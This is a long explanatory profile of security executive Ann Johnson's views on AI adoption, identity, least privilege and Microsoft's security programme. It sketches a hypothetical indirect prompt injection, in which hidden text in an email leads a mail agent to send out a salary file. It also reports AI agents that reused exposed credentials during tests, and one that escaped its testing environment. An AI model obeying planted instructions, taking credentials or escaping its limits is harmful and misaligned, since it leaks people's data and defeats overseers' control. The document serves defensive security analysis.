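# Ann Johnson on responsible AI, secure AI adoption and security governance

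## Who is Ann Johnson, and where has she set out her views on AI?

Ann Johnson is a cybersecurity executive who lives in Seattle. She has led Security Solutions at Mastercard since 4 May 2026. Before that she worked at Microsoft for eleven years, becoming a deputy chief information security officer (CISO) there in 2024. A CISO is the executive responsible for an organisation's information security, and each deputy CISO at Microsoft covers one product or function. Johnson has talked and written about AI and security for years, mostly to other executives, in blog posts, interviews and *Afternoon Cyber Tea*, the podcast she hosted for Microsoft.

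According to Mastercard's *Ann Johnson*, a biography on the company's website, she is now an executive vice president, sits on the management committee, and directs the company's customer and partner strategies for security, fraud, identity and payment disputes. *Ann Johnson* on the website of HUMAN Security, a security company on whose board she sits, also lists the Mastercard post. *Ann Johnson* on the website of M12, Microsoft's venture fund, still lists her older post in business development at Microsoft.

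### From login tokens to payments

Johnson planned to become a lawyer and had a scholarship offer from a law school, but she went to Los Angeles instead and got into technology "pretty accidentally", as she told Rubin (2026) in *At the crossroads of AI, cybersecurity and commerce*. Her degree is in communications and political science. She started out in networks, and in Last Week in AWS's *The Latest on Microsoft Security with Ann Johnson* (2025) she told the host, Corey Quinn, that she is neither a coder nor an engineer. The last program she wrote was a game of Pong for a college class. "Everything, to me is an architecture problem," she said, and she accordingly discussed AI in that interview in terms of data, access and identities across a whole organisation, rather than the inner workings of AI models.

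Johnson's move into security began with a hardware token from RSA Security, which an employer had given her to reach the company network from outside. She studied how it worked, applied to RSA and joined in 2000. There she built a business in identity protection and verification, which secured online banking and card payments. The central problem in that work is establishing whether the party at the other end of a connection is who it claims to be, and much of her thinking about AI still starts with identity.

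She stayed at RSA for 13 years, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, then became president of the security firm Qualys and later chief executive of Boundless Spatial. Microsoft recruited her in 2015. Its customers were pressing for ways to secure their data in Office and on Azure, its cloud platform, and by her account, in an interview that Microsoft published, the company "did not know how to talk to customers about it", whereas she did. She later ran Microsoft's investment and partner strategy for security, compliance and identity, and Mastercard's biography also lists an undated period as "executive security advisor". The move to Mastercard takes her back to payments and fraud. She told Rubin that the industry is entering an era of "agentic commerce", in which AI systems shop on people's behalf.

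### Her last job at Microsoft

Igor Tsyganskiy became Microsoft's CISO at the end of 2023 and decided that the job was too big for one person. During 2024 he appointed deputies for separate areas and brought them together in a Cybersecurity Governance Council, as part of Microsoft's company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. SecurityWeek counted 14 deputies, all of whom report to Tsyganskiy. Those attached to a product also report to the executive who runs it, so Mark Russinovich, the deputy for Azure, reports to both Tsyganskiy and the head of Microsoft's cloud business. This arrangement is meant to give product leaders expert advice on their own risks and the chief executive an overall picture. Johnson compared the system to large banks, which have long had separate security officers for areas such as retail banking and wealthy clients. She said most of the deputies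 would have the title of CISO at another company.

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* lists Yonatan Zunger as responsible for AI, Shawn Bowen for gaming, Igor Sakhnov for identity, John Lambert for the study of threats, and Johnson for a new Customer Security Management Office. Zunger told Microsoft that he tried to think of all the ways in which things involving AI could go wrong and to have a plan for each. His team also tested all generative AI software before Microsoft released it.

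Customers kept asking Microsoft's security staff to explain how the company protected itself, which took time away from their security work. In May 2024, Tsyganskiy asked Johnson to build a small team that could take those meetings, write blog posts and give interviews. She described her office as the "front door" to the company's security organisation. Her team answered questions such as how Microsoft hunts for intruders, which products it uses, and how the customer's own defences compare. When a question needed a specialist, the team called in the deputy for that product.

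Johnson's team included the group that produces security training for all Microsoft employees, and according to her Microsoft speaker biography, *Ann Johnson*, she was responsible for security risk management, standards and governance for the sales and partner organisation. But Zunger was responsible for designing and testing the safeguards in Microsoft's AI products. On AI security, Johnson was an adviser and spokesperson, and when she explained how Microsoft protected its AI, she was mostly describing her colleagues' work.

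Johnson spent her days with companies that were trying to adopt new technology safely, so she had good reason to know what they found hard. She is a less reliable source on whether a given Microsoft control works, because she didn't build the controls and wasn't free to describe them as she liked. She was aware of this problem. "I didn't come on your podcast to sound like a Microsoft commercial," she told Quinn, and then praised the company's security programme at some length. In the same conversation she conceded that Microsoft had deserved criticism and had let too many old weaknesses accumulate.

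### The ideas her advice rests on

Johnson likes to describe the history of security as a series of eras, as she did to Rubin in April 2026. She said that when she started in 2000, all but the largest organisations spent more on coffee than on cybersecurity. What they did spend went on firewalls and other barriers to keep intruders out of the company network. They trusted anyone inside the network by default, so an attacker needed to get through only once.

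Between about 2010 and 2012 the industry moved to what she calls "assumed breach". Defenders assumed that someone had already broken in, so they concentrated on finding the intruder quickly and divided the network into segments to keep a break-in from spreading. (Russinovich dates the change a little later. He said in 2025 that Microsoft had taken this approach for close to a decade.) Sakhnov, who trained his own team to think this way, still wanted strong protection, but he expected every protection to fail at some point and planned for the hours afterwards.

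Zero trust came next, in 2018 or 2019 by Johnson's reckoning. Under this security approach, an organisation verifies every request for access and trusts no user, device or program on the basis of location, so a laptop in the head office is trusted no more than one in a café. Access depends instead on identity, meaning who or what is asking and what it is allowed to have. Johnson therefore calls identity "the control plane", the layer at which an organisation decides who can do what.

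Her account of zero trust already includes least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An organisation can have one without the other, because zero trust means checking every request, while least privilege limits how much a successful request can obtain. Suppose a thief steals a payroll clerk's password and gets past the checks. Least privilege would limit the thief to the payroll system, but if nobody removed the clerk's old permission to open the customer database, the thief can open that too.

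Johnson places the latest break in April 2026, the month of her interview with Rubin. In her view, Mythos, an Anthropic AI model with strong hacking skills, had shifted the paradigm within two weeks. Her advice was to go back to fundamentals and take "secure by design" seriously, which means building security into a product from the start. She had said much the same to Microsoft's interviewer a year or so earlier, when she declared the industry "past the point where security is bolted on after the fact", so Mythos seems to have changed the urgency of her advice more than its content.

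Generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, produces text, images or code on request. An AI agent can also take actions, such as sending messages or changing files. Johnson gives the example of asking her agent to find the best price, shipping and availability for a pair of shoes, which saves her from searching twenty websites. To buy the shoes as well, the agent would need access to an account and a means of payment, and the shop would need a way to tell whose agent it is.

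A non-human identity is the account or credential by which a device, program or AI agent is recognised and given access. Johnson was criticising how these are managed before agents became her main example. She told Quinn that companies manage people's identities reasonably well, but that the industry is "lousy" at managing those of services, machines and devices. This is partly because there are so many of them and partly because of their age. An oil rig or a production line may run for 25 years on equipment that has to keep working and that its owner cannot easily update or replace. She hopes that AI will help by detecting when a device behaves oddly and determining whether an attacker has got into it or it has merely broken down. But she also sees AI agents as a large new source of non-human identities.

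She also uses "AI" to mean more than generative AI. She talked with Quinn about using it to forecast which regions will run short of food and water, and to search organisations' records for signs of attack, evidence she believes most of them already hold. Much of her praise for AI concerns security tools of this kind, which help defenders, so it does not imply that she thinks a chatbot or an agent is safe to install.

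### Where to find her views

Johnson has not set out her position on AI in a single statement. Her views are spread across sources of uneven value, of which the interviews are the most informative.

The conversation with Quinn is the least guarded. It is long and survives as a transcript, and Quinn often mocks large technology companies. Johnson told him that AI already available could automate 90 to 95% of the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, leaving the hardest cases to people. She gave no source for the figure, so it is best read as a sign of her optimism. She also said that she does not want AI writing books, a remark that does little to promote Microsoft's products. Rubin's interview is more recent and more polished. Rubin is a vice president of communications at Mastercard, which edited the interview for length and clarity and published it eleven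 days before Johnson started work there. In it, Johnson predicts that "the good guys are going to stay ahead" and gives several examples of what AI can do for defenders, but she does not discuss how attackers might respond.

Johnson's words are hard to separate from the journalist's in the SecurityWeek article. Asked about future threats while she was at Microsoft, she said, "I don't think the threat landscape evolves all that much." The journalist explains, in paraphrase, that she meant attackers' motives and targets, which stay the same while their methods change. Read that way, the quotation is compatible with her remarks on Mythos, although without the explanation she would seem to have changed her mind. She still plainly attached more weight to the methods in 2026 than she had before.

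Her signed posts are more deliberate, but less useful on AI than one might expect. Microsoft's list of her posts includes one from February 2020, well before ChatGPT, on what "security AI" could do for defenders. *Cyber resilience begins before the crisis*, from June 2025, covers planning for cyber incidents, particularly how a company should communicate during one. It belongs to a series in which each deputy CISO wrote about their own field. The piece on deploying AI safely, which Microsoft's *Office of the CISO* lists alongside hers, is by Zunger. All these posts appeared on Microsoft's own sites, so they carry her employer's approval as well as her name.

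*Afternoon Cyber Tea* is easily the largest body of material, with 130 numbered episodes since 2019, but it needs the most care because Johnson is the host and mostly asks the questions. The show's home page, The CyberWire's *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson*, carries a notice that guests' opinions are their own and that neither Microsoft nor Johnson necessarily shares them. The CyberWire's *Dawn Song* (2026) shows that the findings about AI models that can discover unknown software flaws were those of the computer scientist Dawn Song, the guest in February 2026. Likewise, Zunger was the guest on the June 2025 episode about the security of AI agents, which was his subject.

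Johnson gives her own opinions in her replies. In The CyberWire's *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson 10.14.25* (2025), she tells Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, that companies still have some way to go before people feel safe to speak openly about security incidents, and that Microsoft has shown leadership on this. She then changes the subject to AI by asking Shaw a question, so the view on AI that follows is his. Her choice of guests is weaker evidence of her opinions, but it gives some indication of her interests. Of the 23 numbered episodes from June 2025 to April 2026, three have AI in the title. AI comes up in several others, but trust, communication and the working life of security chiefs take up more of the schedule.

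Johnson's Microsoft podcast, *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson*, appears to have stopped when she left the company. New episodes had been coming out every second Tuesday, but as of 25 May the latest one listed was from 28 April 2026, six days before she started at Mastercard. It was an interview with Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology. Microsoft created the show and holds the copyright, so Johnson could not simply have taken it with her.

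## How does she think organisations should secure the AI they use?

Johnson's advice starts with identity. She thinks an organisation should know which AI system is requesting access, and on whose behalf, before it grants any. She has said more about this than about any other part of AI security. She has given only a few sentences of advice on data, and on human oversight she has mostly agreed with Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy CISO for AI.

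### Telling one agent from another

Her 2025 complaint about badly managed machine identities came up again in her interview with Rubin a year later. People's identities can be disorganised too. Quinn described to her a company where every product an employee uses gives them another role, until nobody can find the one with far too much access. Johnson wasn't sure he had the technical details right, but she recognised the problem. "Ann Johnson is way too many things in too many places," she told Last Week in AWS, and she thought AI could search for the role.

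By April 2026 she wanted AI to monitor agents too. She told Rubin that it would sort through large volumes of data and determine whether an agent was doing what it was supposed to do. This should work well for devices such as oil rig pumps, which do the same few things for decades, so a strange command stands out. But a shopping agent may do something it has never done before because its owner asked, and Johnson did not explain how the monitoring system would distinguish a new request from a hijacking. She also did not say who would check the monitoring system, which is itself AI and makes mistakes.

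Johnson made her most concrete proposal in *Security in the age of agentic* (2026), an essay from her third week at Mastercard. Security teams used to keep bots out of their systems, but now that people will consent to agents working and shopping for them, the teams have to let the good ones in. She therefore wants a "Know Your Agent" standard for cataloguing and tracking agents. The name echoes "know your customer", the checks banks make before opening an account. She pairs it with "Know Your Merchant", which sorts real shops from fraudulent websites, and "Know Your Fraudster", her own label for tracking likely adversaries.

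The payments industry is already building something similar. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported in September that Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing the risks of agents and were working with Ant International on a shared know-your-agent protocol. Johnson runs Mastercard's security business, so in her essay she is partly arguing for products her company sells. Shops do need some way to recognise agents, whoever sells it. But a catalogue helps mainly with unknown agents and impostors, and is much less useful against a registered agent that somebody has tricked.

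### Data, mostly in other people's words

In the same essay, Johnson lists "robust data protection and retention plans" among the basics that companies still need, along with reviews of old systems. A retention plan sets how long a company keeps each kind of record. Although she does not say so explicitly, this matters for AI because an assistant cannot retrieve a file that the company has deleted.

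Guests on her podcast, Afternoon Cyber Tea, went further than she did. In *Why Cybersecurity Fails Without Trust* (2026), George Finney, a security chief and author, said that before bringing in AI, organisations should ask whether they have a good data governance programme and what the AI will be able to reach. Johnson compared AI with the early days of cloud computing, when governance lagged behind adoption. In *AI* (2023), Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against AI, advised listeners to think about trust boundaries for data and about what they let AI do automatically. Johnson called this helpful and moved on to her next question.

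Johnson's own remarks on data are far less specific than the guidance from Microsoft, her former employer. *Applying security fundamentals to AI*, Microsoft's guide for CISOs, explains that AI exposes old mistakes in permissions because it makes it easier for users to find data they already have access to. This problem is called oversharing. Microsoft suggests testing for it by logging in as an ordinary employee and asking Copilot's research tool about a confidential project. A company that does this every week for a list of secret subjects can close leaks before anyone else discovers them. Microsoft also tells CISOs never to let AI make access decisions, and to use conventional software with fixed rules instead. Its principle of "least agency" extends least privilege from data to abilities, so an assistant that drafts messages should not be able to send them unless its job requires it.

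### The clever new hire

Zunger explained his approach to human oversight in June 2025, as Johnson's guest on the Afternoon Cyber Tea episode *Security and Agentic AI* (2025). In his view, the biggest risk is that people treat AI as "the computer", which gives perfect answers, and this can cause harm without any attacker. He thought they should treat it as a new employee fresh out of school, who is well-spoken and eager to help but may be spectacularly wrong. He did not think this was a reason to avoid AI, because organisations, he said, already build reliable systems out of people, who are also unreliable.

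Zunger advises companies to limit an AI system to the abilities it needs and to put a human check wherever they would put one on a junior employee. They should begin with a manual process, then let the AI suggest actions, and let it act alone only once they have some trust in it. Developers should expect to spend less time building than with ordinary software and far more time testing, because people can phrase a request in countless ways and any of them might cause a mistake. Zunger wanted every system that makes decisions to come with a set of test cases, since people are bad at saying what they want and the cases force them to agree on it.

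Zunger described an agent as AI that can do things, and said that the more it can do, the more an attacker can accomplish by confusing it. He worried about employees who quickly build their own agents and run them under their personal logins. When Johnson asked how agents change trust, identity and control inside a company, he replied that to a first approximation they don't. Each agent needs the right identity, limited access and monitoring, like any other software. Because it is also fallible in the way people are, it needs the checks companies use on people, such as a second reviewer before a decision becomes final.

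Johnson agreed with nearly all of this, but hosts tend to agree with colleagues, so her approval is weak evidence of what she would have said unprompted. She added a story of her own about a hard problem at Microsoft, for which she and a colleague had brought in the company's leading expert. The expert wrote down what the problem was and how they would resolve it. The colleague replied that Copilot had given a different answer, and the expert politely explained that Copilot wasn't entirely right. Johnson also warned that people underestimate how complex software development is, and that AI is "not a easy button for people to push" and does not remove the complexity.

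The story supports Zunger's point about misplaced trust and also shows a weakness in human checks. This check worked because the person doing it knew the subject better than almost anyone. If the colleague had been alone with Copilot, the wrong answer would probably have gone uncorrected.

### An illustration: the salary file

This hypothetical example is not Johnson's. A company of 300 people buys an AI assistant that answers each employee's questions using the files that employee has permission to open. Three years earlier, someone in human resources saved the annual pay review spreadsheet in a folder open to all employees, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. When an account manager asks the assistant what a fair salary for her job would be, it finds the spreadsheet and quotes her colleagues' pay. The assistant has used only files she was allowed to open, and nobody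 has broken into the system.

A month later the company adds an agent that reads the account manager's mail and sends replies from her account. A stranger sends her an email with instructions for the agent hidden in white text on a white background. They are to find the latest pay figures and send them to the stranger. The agent treats the text as a legitimate instruction and sends the salary file in an email that appears to come from the account manager. Microsoft calls this an indirect prompt injection and describes the same trick in job applications, which can contain hidden text with instructions to praise the candidate.

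Data labels could have stopped both leaks. If human resources had labelled the spreadsheet confidential, and both the assistant and the mail system had enforced the label, the assistant would not have opened the file and the mail system would not have sent it. But labels protect only labelled files, and people rarely go back to label an old spreadsheet in the wrong folder. The label may also be lost when someone copies the figures into a new document.

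If the agent had had a separate identity, the company could have seen that the agent sent the message, and could have switched it off without locking out the account manager. The company could also have applied least privilege, because an agent that uses her account gets all her access. A separate identity would not have prevented either leak by itself.

Least privilege helps most in this case. If only human resources can open the folder, the assistant finds nothing and the agent has nothing to send. A rule that the agent may write only to existing customers would also stop it from writing to the stranger. Restricting access to the file doesn't help when the agent works for someone who needs it. The head of human resources must be able to open the pay review, so an agent working for her may need to open it too, and hidden text in her mail could start the same chain of events.

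Logging lets the company find out afterwards which file was leaked, when and to whom, if somebody reads the logs, but it doesn't prevent leaks. Human approval would have caught the email if the account manager had checked the address and the attachment before she clicked. She is more likely to check the first message of the day than the fiftieth. Approval would not have stopped the first leak, because people don't think of an answer to a question as an action that needs approval.

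Of these controls, Johnson talks most about identity and least privilege. She mentions retention only briefly, but deleting pay reviews after two years would also have helped the company.

### Has the threat changed?

Johnson told SecurityWeek that she expected existing threats to continue, with ransomware and fraudulent business emails from criminals and espionage from governments. Asked the same question, her fellow deputy CISO Mark Russinovich named governments and AI as the two main threats, because AI would let attackers probe and attack systems automatically in ways not possible before. In May 2026, after Mythos appeared, Johnson wrote that the dynamics had "drastically changed".

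Her view of who attacks and why has not changed, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) shares it. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. However, she has moved towards Russinovich on how much the change in methods matters. In her May essay she wrote that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw had fallen from days to hours. She gave no source for this. A company that installs updates every Friday is a few days late when attackers need several days, but if they need only three hours, a flaw that becomes public on a Monday leaves it exposed for most of the week.

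After Mythos, Johnson recommended a return to fundamentals. She wrote that most breaches have had the same three causes for decades: stolen credentials, unpatched vulnerabilities and exceptions. An exception is a case excused from the rules, such as an old server that nobody updates because an update would break an important program. If AI mainly helps attackers find these weaknesses faster, fixing them matters more than before.

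Johnson stresses "secure by design" more than any other fundamental, but it covers only part of her list. Finding flaws during development reduces the number of vulnerabilities to patch later, but it does little about a stolen password or an exception a manager granted in 2015. It is also advice for organisations that make software. A hospital that buys its software cannot redesign the product, though it can choose careful suppliers and install their patches promptly.

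### Are the good guys staying ahead?

Johnson was optimistic about AI before Mythos, telling her guests on Afternoon Cyber Tea in October 2023 that she had been saying for years that it would shift the advantage towards defenders. She reasoned partly that AI would ease an old imbalance, in which defenders have to protect everything while attackers need to find only one weakness. Zunger later gave a fuller version of the argument, saying that skilled attackers succeed largely by trying repeatedly until someone leaves a door open. In Zunger's view, no company could afford enough people to check every door all the time, but AI agents could do it.

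Her forecast that "the good guys are going to stay ahead" has no date or measure, so no single bad month can refute it. The evidence on it from autumn 2026 was mixed at first. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin also reported a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do.

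Chismon's argument directly challenges Johnson's earlier claim to Quinn that automating most security operations was already just a matter of implementation and architecture. He regards safe autonomous defence as an unsolved problem. An attacker's program either gets in or doesn't, and automated tools work well with a signal that clear. Defenders have no equivalent signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off the staff's remote access or a new firewall rule can stop the business from trading. So, he argues, a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), the NCSC still sees plenty that defenders can do with AI, but Chismon would start with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports.

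They differ most sharply over patching. Johnson wants companies to automate more of it, and for office laptops she has the better case, because a faulty update is usually easy to reverse and waiting for a committee gives the attacker time. But she also told Rubin that she looks forward to AI automatically patching connected devices, including medical equipment and oil rigs. A mistake there could injure someone and may be very hard to undo. Under Chismon's test, which is based partly on how critical an action is and whether it can be reversed, those devices would be among the last to be patched automatically.

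*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap, capable open models with hacking tools that security testers had written for defensive use. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

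None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples, a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, would fit in Johnson's essay. (Martin writes for The Record, whose parent company belongs to Mastercard, but the title of the NCSC's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), also describes the weaknesses as familiar.) The attacks were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

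By the end of November, Johnson's forecast looked too optimistic in the short run, but her advice looked sound. Attacks that good practice could have prevented still harm the many organisations that neglect it. The defenders who stay ahead may be those who already followed good practice. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) went further, warning that progress in the most advanced models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

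### Agents that exceed their access

The attackers Johnson described to SecurityWeek were criminals and spies with motives. Over the summer of 2026, however, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests with no such person directing them. Martin reported that in most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. Least privilege does not fully prevent this, because it limits only what an agent can do with its own account. An agent that finds someone else's password in a file can do whatever that person can do. Companies therefore have to remove stray passwords as well as restrict the agent, a problem that goes back to the first of Johnson's three causes.

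In July, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and got into systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face, as Umoh reported in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree* (2026). This is a harder case because identifying the agent would not have contained it. A company that runs such an agent needs to keep its monitoring and logs where the agent cannot change them. Johnson's interviews and May essay do not discuss agents that escape their limits, and her proposal to have AI check on agents works only if the agents cannot interfere with the checker.

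Ed McLaughlin, president and chief technology officer of Mastercard, Johnson's new employer, wants to know which AI agent is making a purchase, who permitted it and what it may buy, and he wants a human to be able to refuse. Umoh raised the case of an agent that stays within its budget but books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. That agent would meet McLaughlin's first three requirements, because it is the right agent, its owner authorised it and it is allowed to buy flights. Only a person who checked the date before payment would catch the mistake.

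## How is her advice tied to Microsoft's security programme and responsible AI principles?

While Johnson was advising Microsoft's customers, Microsoft was repairing its own security through a programme called the Secure Future Initiative. The programme addressed much the same problems as her advice: identity, neglected old systems and slow patching. Her last job at Microsoft also came out of this programme. Her connection to the company's responsible AI principles is much looser.

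### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated for the US government and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

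The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token that goes with each later request, and the signing key marks the token as genuine. Anyone who has the key can make tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw, Microsoft's business email service accepted its tokens too. The hackers could therefore open almost any account on that service.

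Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped that year after a large cloud outage, with no automatic system to replace them and no alert for keys that were too old. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation of the theft. It soon realised it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

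The case supports Johnson's emphasis on identity. It also shows that checking every request, as zero trust requires, is not enough if a forgery can pass the check. The Board recommended a separate key for each customer, which would have limited the damage, much as least privilege does. The Board also noted that the industry links the same group to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, where Johnson was working at the time.

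### From three themes to six pillars

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. Microsoft's *A new world of security* (2023) set out three themes: AI for cyber defence, better software engineering, and stronger international rules to protect civilians from cyberattacks. In an email to its engineers on the day of the launch, Microsoft (2023) promised to replace signing keys automatically, with no human access to them, and to halve the time needed to deal with vulnerabilities in its cloud services.

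In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, this time by Russian intelligence. The hackers had entered through an old test account without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The Board's report followed in the spring, and Microsoft expanded the programme in May. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) cited both intrusions as reasons for the expansion.

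The first of the expanded programme's three principles is the familiar "secure by design". "Secure by default" means that protections are on from the start and are not optional, and "secure operations" that Microsoft keeps improving its controls and monitoring. The engineering work falls under six pillars, each with its own targets. (A tenant, in the second, is an organisation's or team's separate area within a cloud service.)

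| Pillar | Example of a target from May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identities and secrets | Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for all user accounts |
| Tenants and production systems | Continuous least-privilege access for all applications and users |
| Networks | Isolation and segmentation of all production environments |
| Engineering systems | A complete inventory of the software used to deploy and run products |
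| Monitoring and detection | At least two years' retention of all security logs |
| Response and remediation | Faster fixes for serious cloud vulnerabilities and more accurate public messaging |

Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security and told them to review the programme every week. The new deputy CISOs shared responsibility for the programme with the engineering teams. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority, such as a new feature.

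AI was the first theme of the 2023 launch, but none of the six pillars mentions it. The expansion dealt with older problems, such as a key that should have expired and an unsecured test account. Johnson's list of the usual causes of breaches (stolen credentials, unpatched vulnerabilities and exceptions to the rules) closely matches the pillars. She had worked on identity for more than twenty years by then, so she almost certainly didn't get these ideas from the programme, but it gave her a large example to talk about.

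It also gave her a job leading the Customer Security Management Office. *Securing our future* (2024), the first update after the expansion, said Microsoft had set up the office to improve its public messaging and its dealings with customers over security incidents. The Board had just criticised Microsoft for leaving a false explanation uncorrected for months, so the office was partly a response to the Board.

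### Johnson's account of the repairs

In early 2025 Quinn asked Johnson what had changed since Microsoft's run of security problems. She told Last Week in AWS that Nadella and Charlie Bell, then head of Microsoft's security organisation, had "kicked off" the programme the previous May, which is when it was expanded. She attributed the problems to technical debt, the backlog of old systems and postponed repairs that builds up when a company rushes new products to market. She said that Microsoft was about to turn 50 and had a lot to clean up, and that its customers had the same problem.

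Technical debt explains part of what happened, since the 2016 key and the forgotten test account were both leftovers. But the Board also described how Microsoft chose to stop replacing keys and did not prioritise building the automatic system that would have made that decision safe. Other large cloud providers had been working on this kind of threat since attacks on Google and other companies in 2009. Johnson's comparison with her customers makes the failure sound more ordinary than the Board thought, and she mentioned neither the intrusion nor the Board in her answer to Quinn.

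She said that "34,000 full-time equivalent people" were working on security every day. The number comes from Microsoft's September 2024 report and measures labour, so two engineers who each spend half their time on security count as one. It shows that Microsoft was making a very large effort, but it does not measure the results.

Johnson also told Quinn that Microsoft had transformed its culture. She had been more cautious some months earlier, when Vasu Jakkal, a security executive at Microsoft, quoted her in a newsletter. "We have to get the culture piece right," Johnson said, warning that the company would otherwise lose momentum. She was counting on training, pay, the deputy CISOs and new risk processes to maintain that momentum. By July 2026 more than 99% of full-time employees had completed the mandatory training, but that only shows they took the course. It would be more useful to know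 how often managers had delayed a feature to fix a security flaw, as Nadella told them to.

Johnson accepted that Microsoft deserved criticism, and said people should call the company out because it makes the company better. But she objected to abuse of individuals. She wanted critics to say that something bad had happened without calling her terrible for it. Part of her job was to keep her team from becoming demoralised when they read the news.

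This is a reasonable request on behalf of engineers who inherited old systems, but it shouldn't protect the executives who made the decisions. The Board wanted Microsoft to hold its senior leaders accountable for the repairs. Johnson doesn't seem to disagree, since she praised the link between security and executives' pay.

### How much has Microsoft improved?

Johnson said that Microsoft had "really, really hardened the environment" in about a year. The company's own figures are consistent with improvement. *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft's July progress update, reports that phishing-resistant multifactor authentication now protects 99.97% of "user/device pairs". When someone signs in this way, for instance with a passkey, a fake website can't capture anything it can reuse. Microsoft had also revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources and reached 98.7% on a measure of how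 well it keeps credentials from working across internal boundaries.

The figures are hard to compare over time. Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, a commentary on an earlier progress report, put phishing-resistant sign-in at 92%, but for "employee productivity accounts", which are a different group. Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused apps by July 2026, but it had already counted 730,000 removals by May 2024. If it counted the same way throughout, about half of the removals came before the date Johnson gave for the start of the programme.

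The remaining 0.03% also matters, because the Russian hackers needed only one neglected account. If Microsoft had a million user/device pairs, 99.97% coverage would leave 300 without the protection.

According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, so if the total hasn't changed, the other ten were further behind. Progress is steady but slower than Johnson's description of the first year would suggest.

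Outside experts were mostly favourable about the first progress report. In TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* (2024), the security analyst Kevin Beaumont called it a good start, and Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, praised the new lines of accountability. Alex Stamos, the security chief of SentinelOne, liked the organisational changes but had seen no "practical, technical or transparency improvements yet". He wanted Microsoft to publish a full technical explanation of the Russian intrusion. SentinelOne competes with Microsoft, so Stamos had a commercial interest, but his request was specific and Microsoft could have met it.

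Later opinions differed more. According to Practical 365, Microsoft had clearly invested a great deal of time, money and brainpower. heise online's *Microsofts Secure Future Initiative*, an opinion piece, dismissed the programme as "security theater". One of its examples was Microsoft's use of engineers in China supervised by "digital escorts", a practice that had angered the US defence secretary. The sign-in figures would not reveal such a problem, because an engineer the customer would not want on the job can still log in with a valid passkey.

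Geller reported in *Accountability, oversight and AI* (September 2026) that Microsoft's leaders believed the programme was producing results. The evidence still comes largely from Microsoft, and most of it is a count of the protections in place, which doesn't show how many attacks they have stopped. Johnson was probably right that Microsoft was harder to break into in 2025 than in 2023, but nobody outside the company could check how much harder.

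### Was she selling something?

Johnson told Quinn that the Office of the CISO, where she worked, was part of Bell's organisation, as were the teams that build the security products Microsoft sells. Her advice to customers therefore came from a part of the business with a commercial interest in selling them more products.

The Board's report contains a good reason to worry about this. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because its staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a detailed log of access to mailboxes. Microsoft included that log only in a premium service. Customers without that service could not have spotted the hackers in the same way, even though the hackers got in because of Microsoft's mistakes. The Board said that cloud companies should stop charging extra for such logs, and noted that Microsoft had charged extra for them "until recently".

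This objection does little to weaken Johnson's basic advice. Strong sign-in, limited access and prompt patching are useful whoever supplies the tools, and the Board, which had no products to sell, also made identity central to its recommendations. Johnson has kept recommending these fundamentals since leaving Microsoft, although Mastercard also sells security services.

Her enthusiasm for AI in security operations deserves more suspicion. Microsoft was selling AI security products when Johnson said that AI could already automate most of a security team's work. Its 2023 launch post promoted one of them, Security Copilot, as a way to cope with a worldwide shortage of more than three million security workers.

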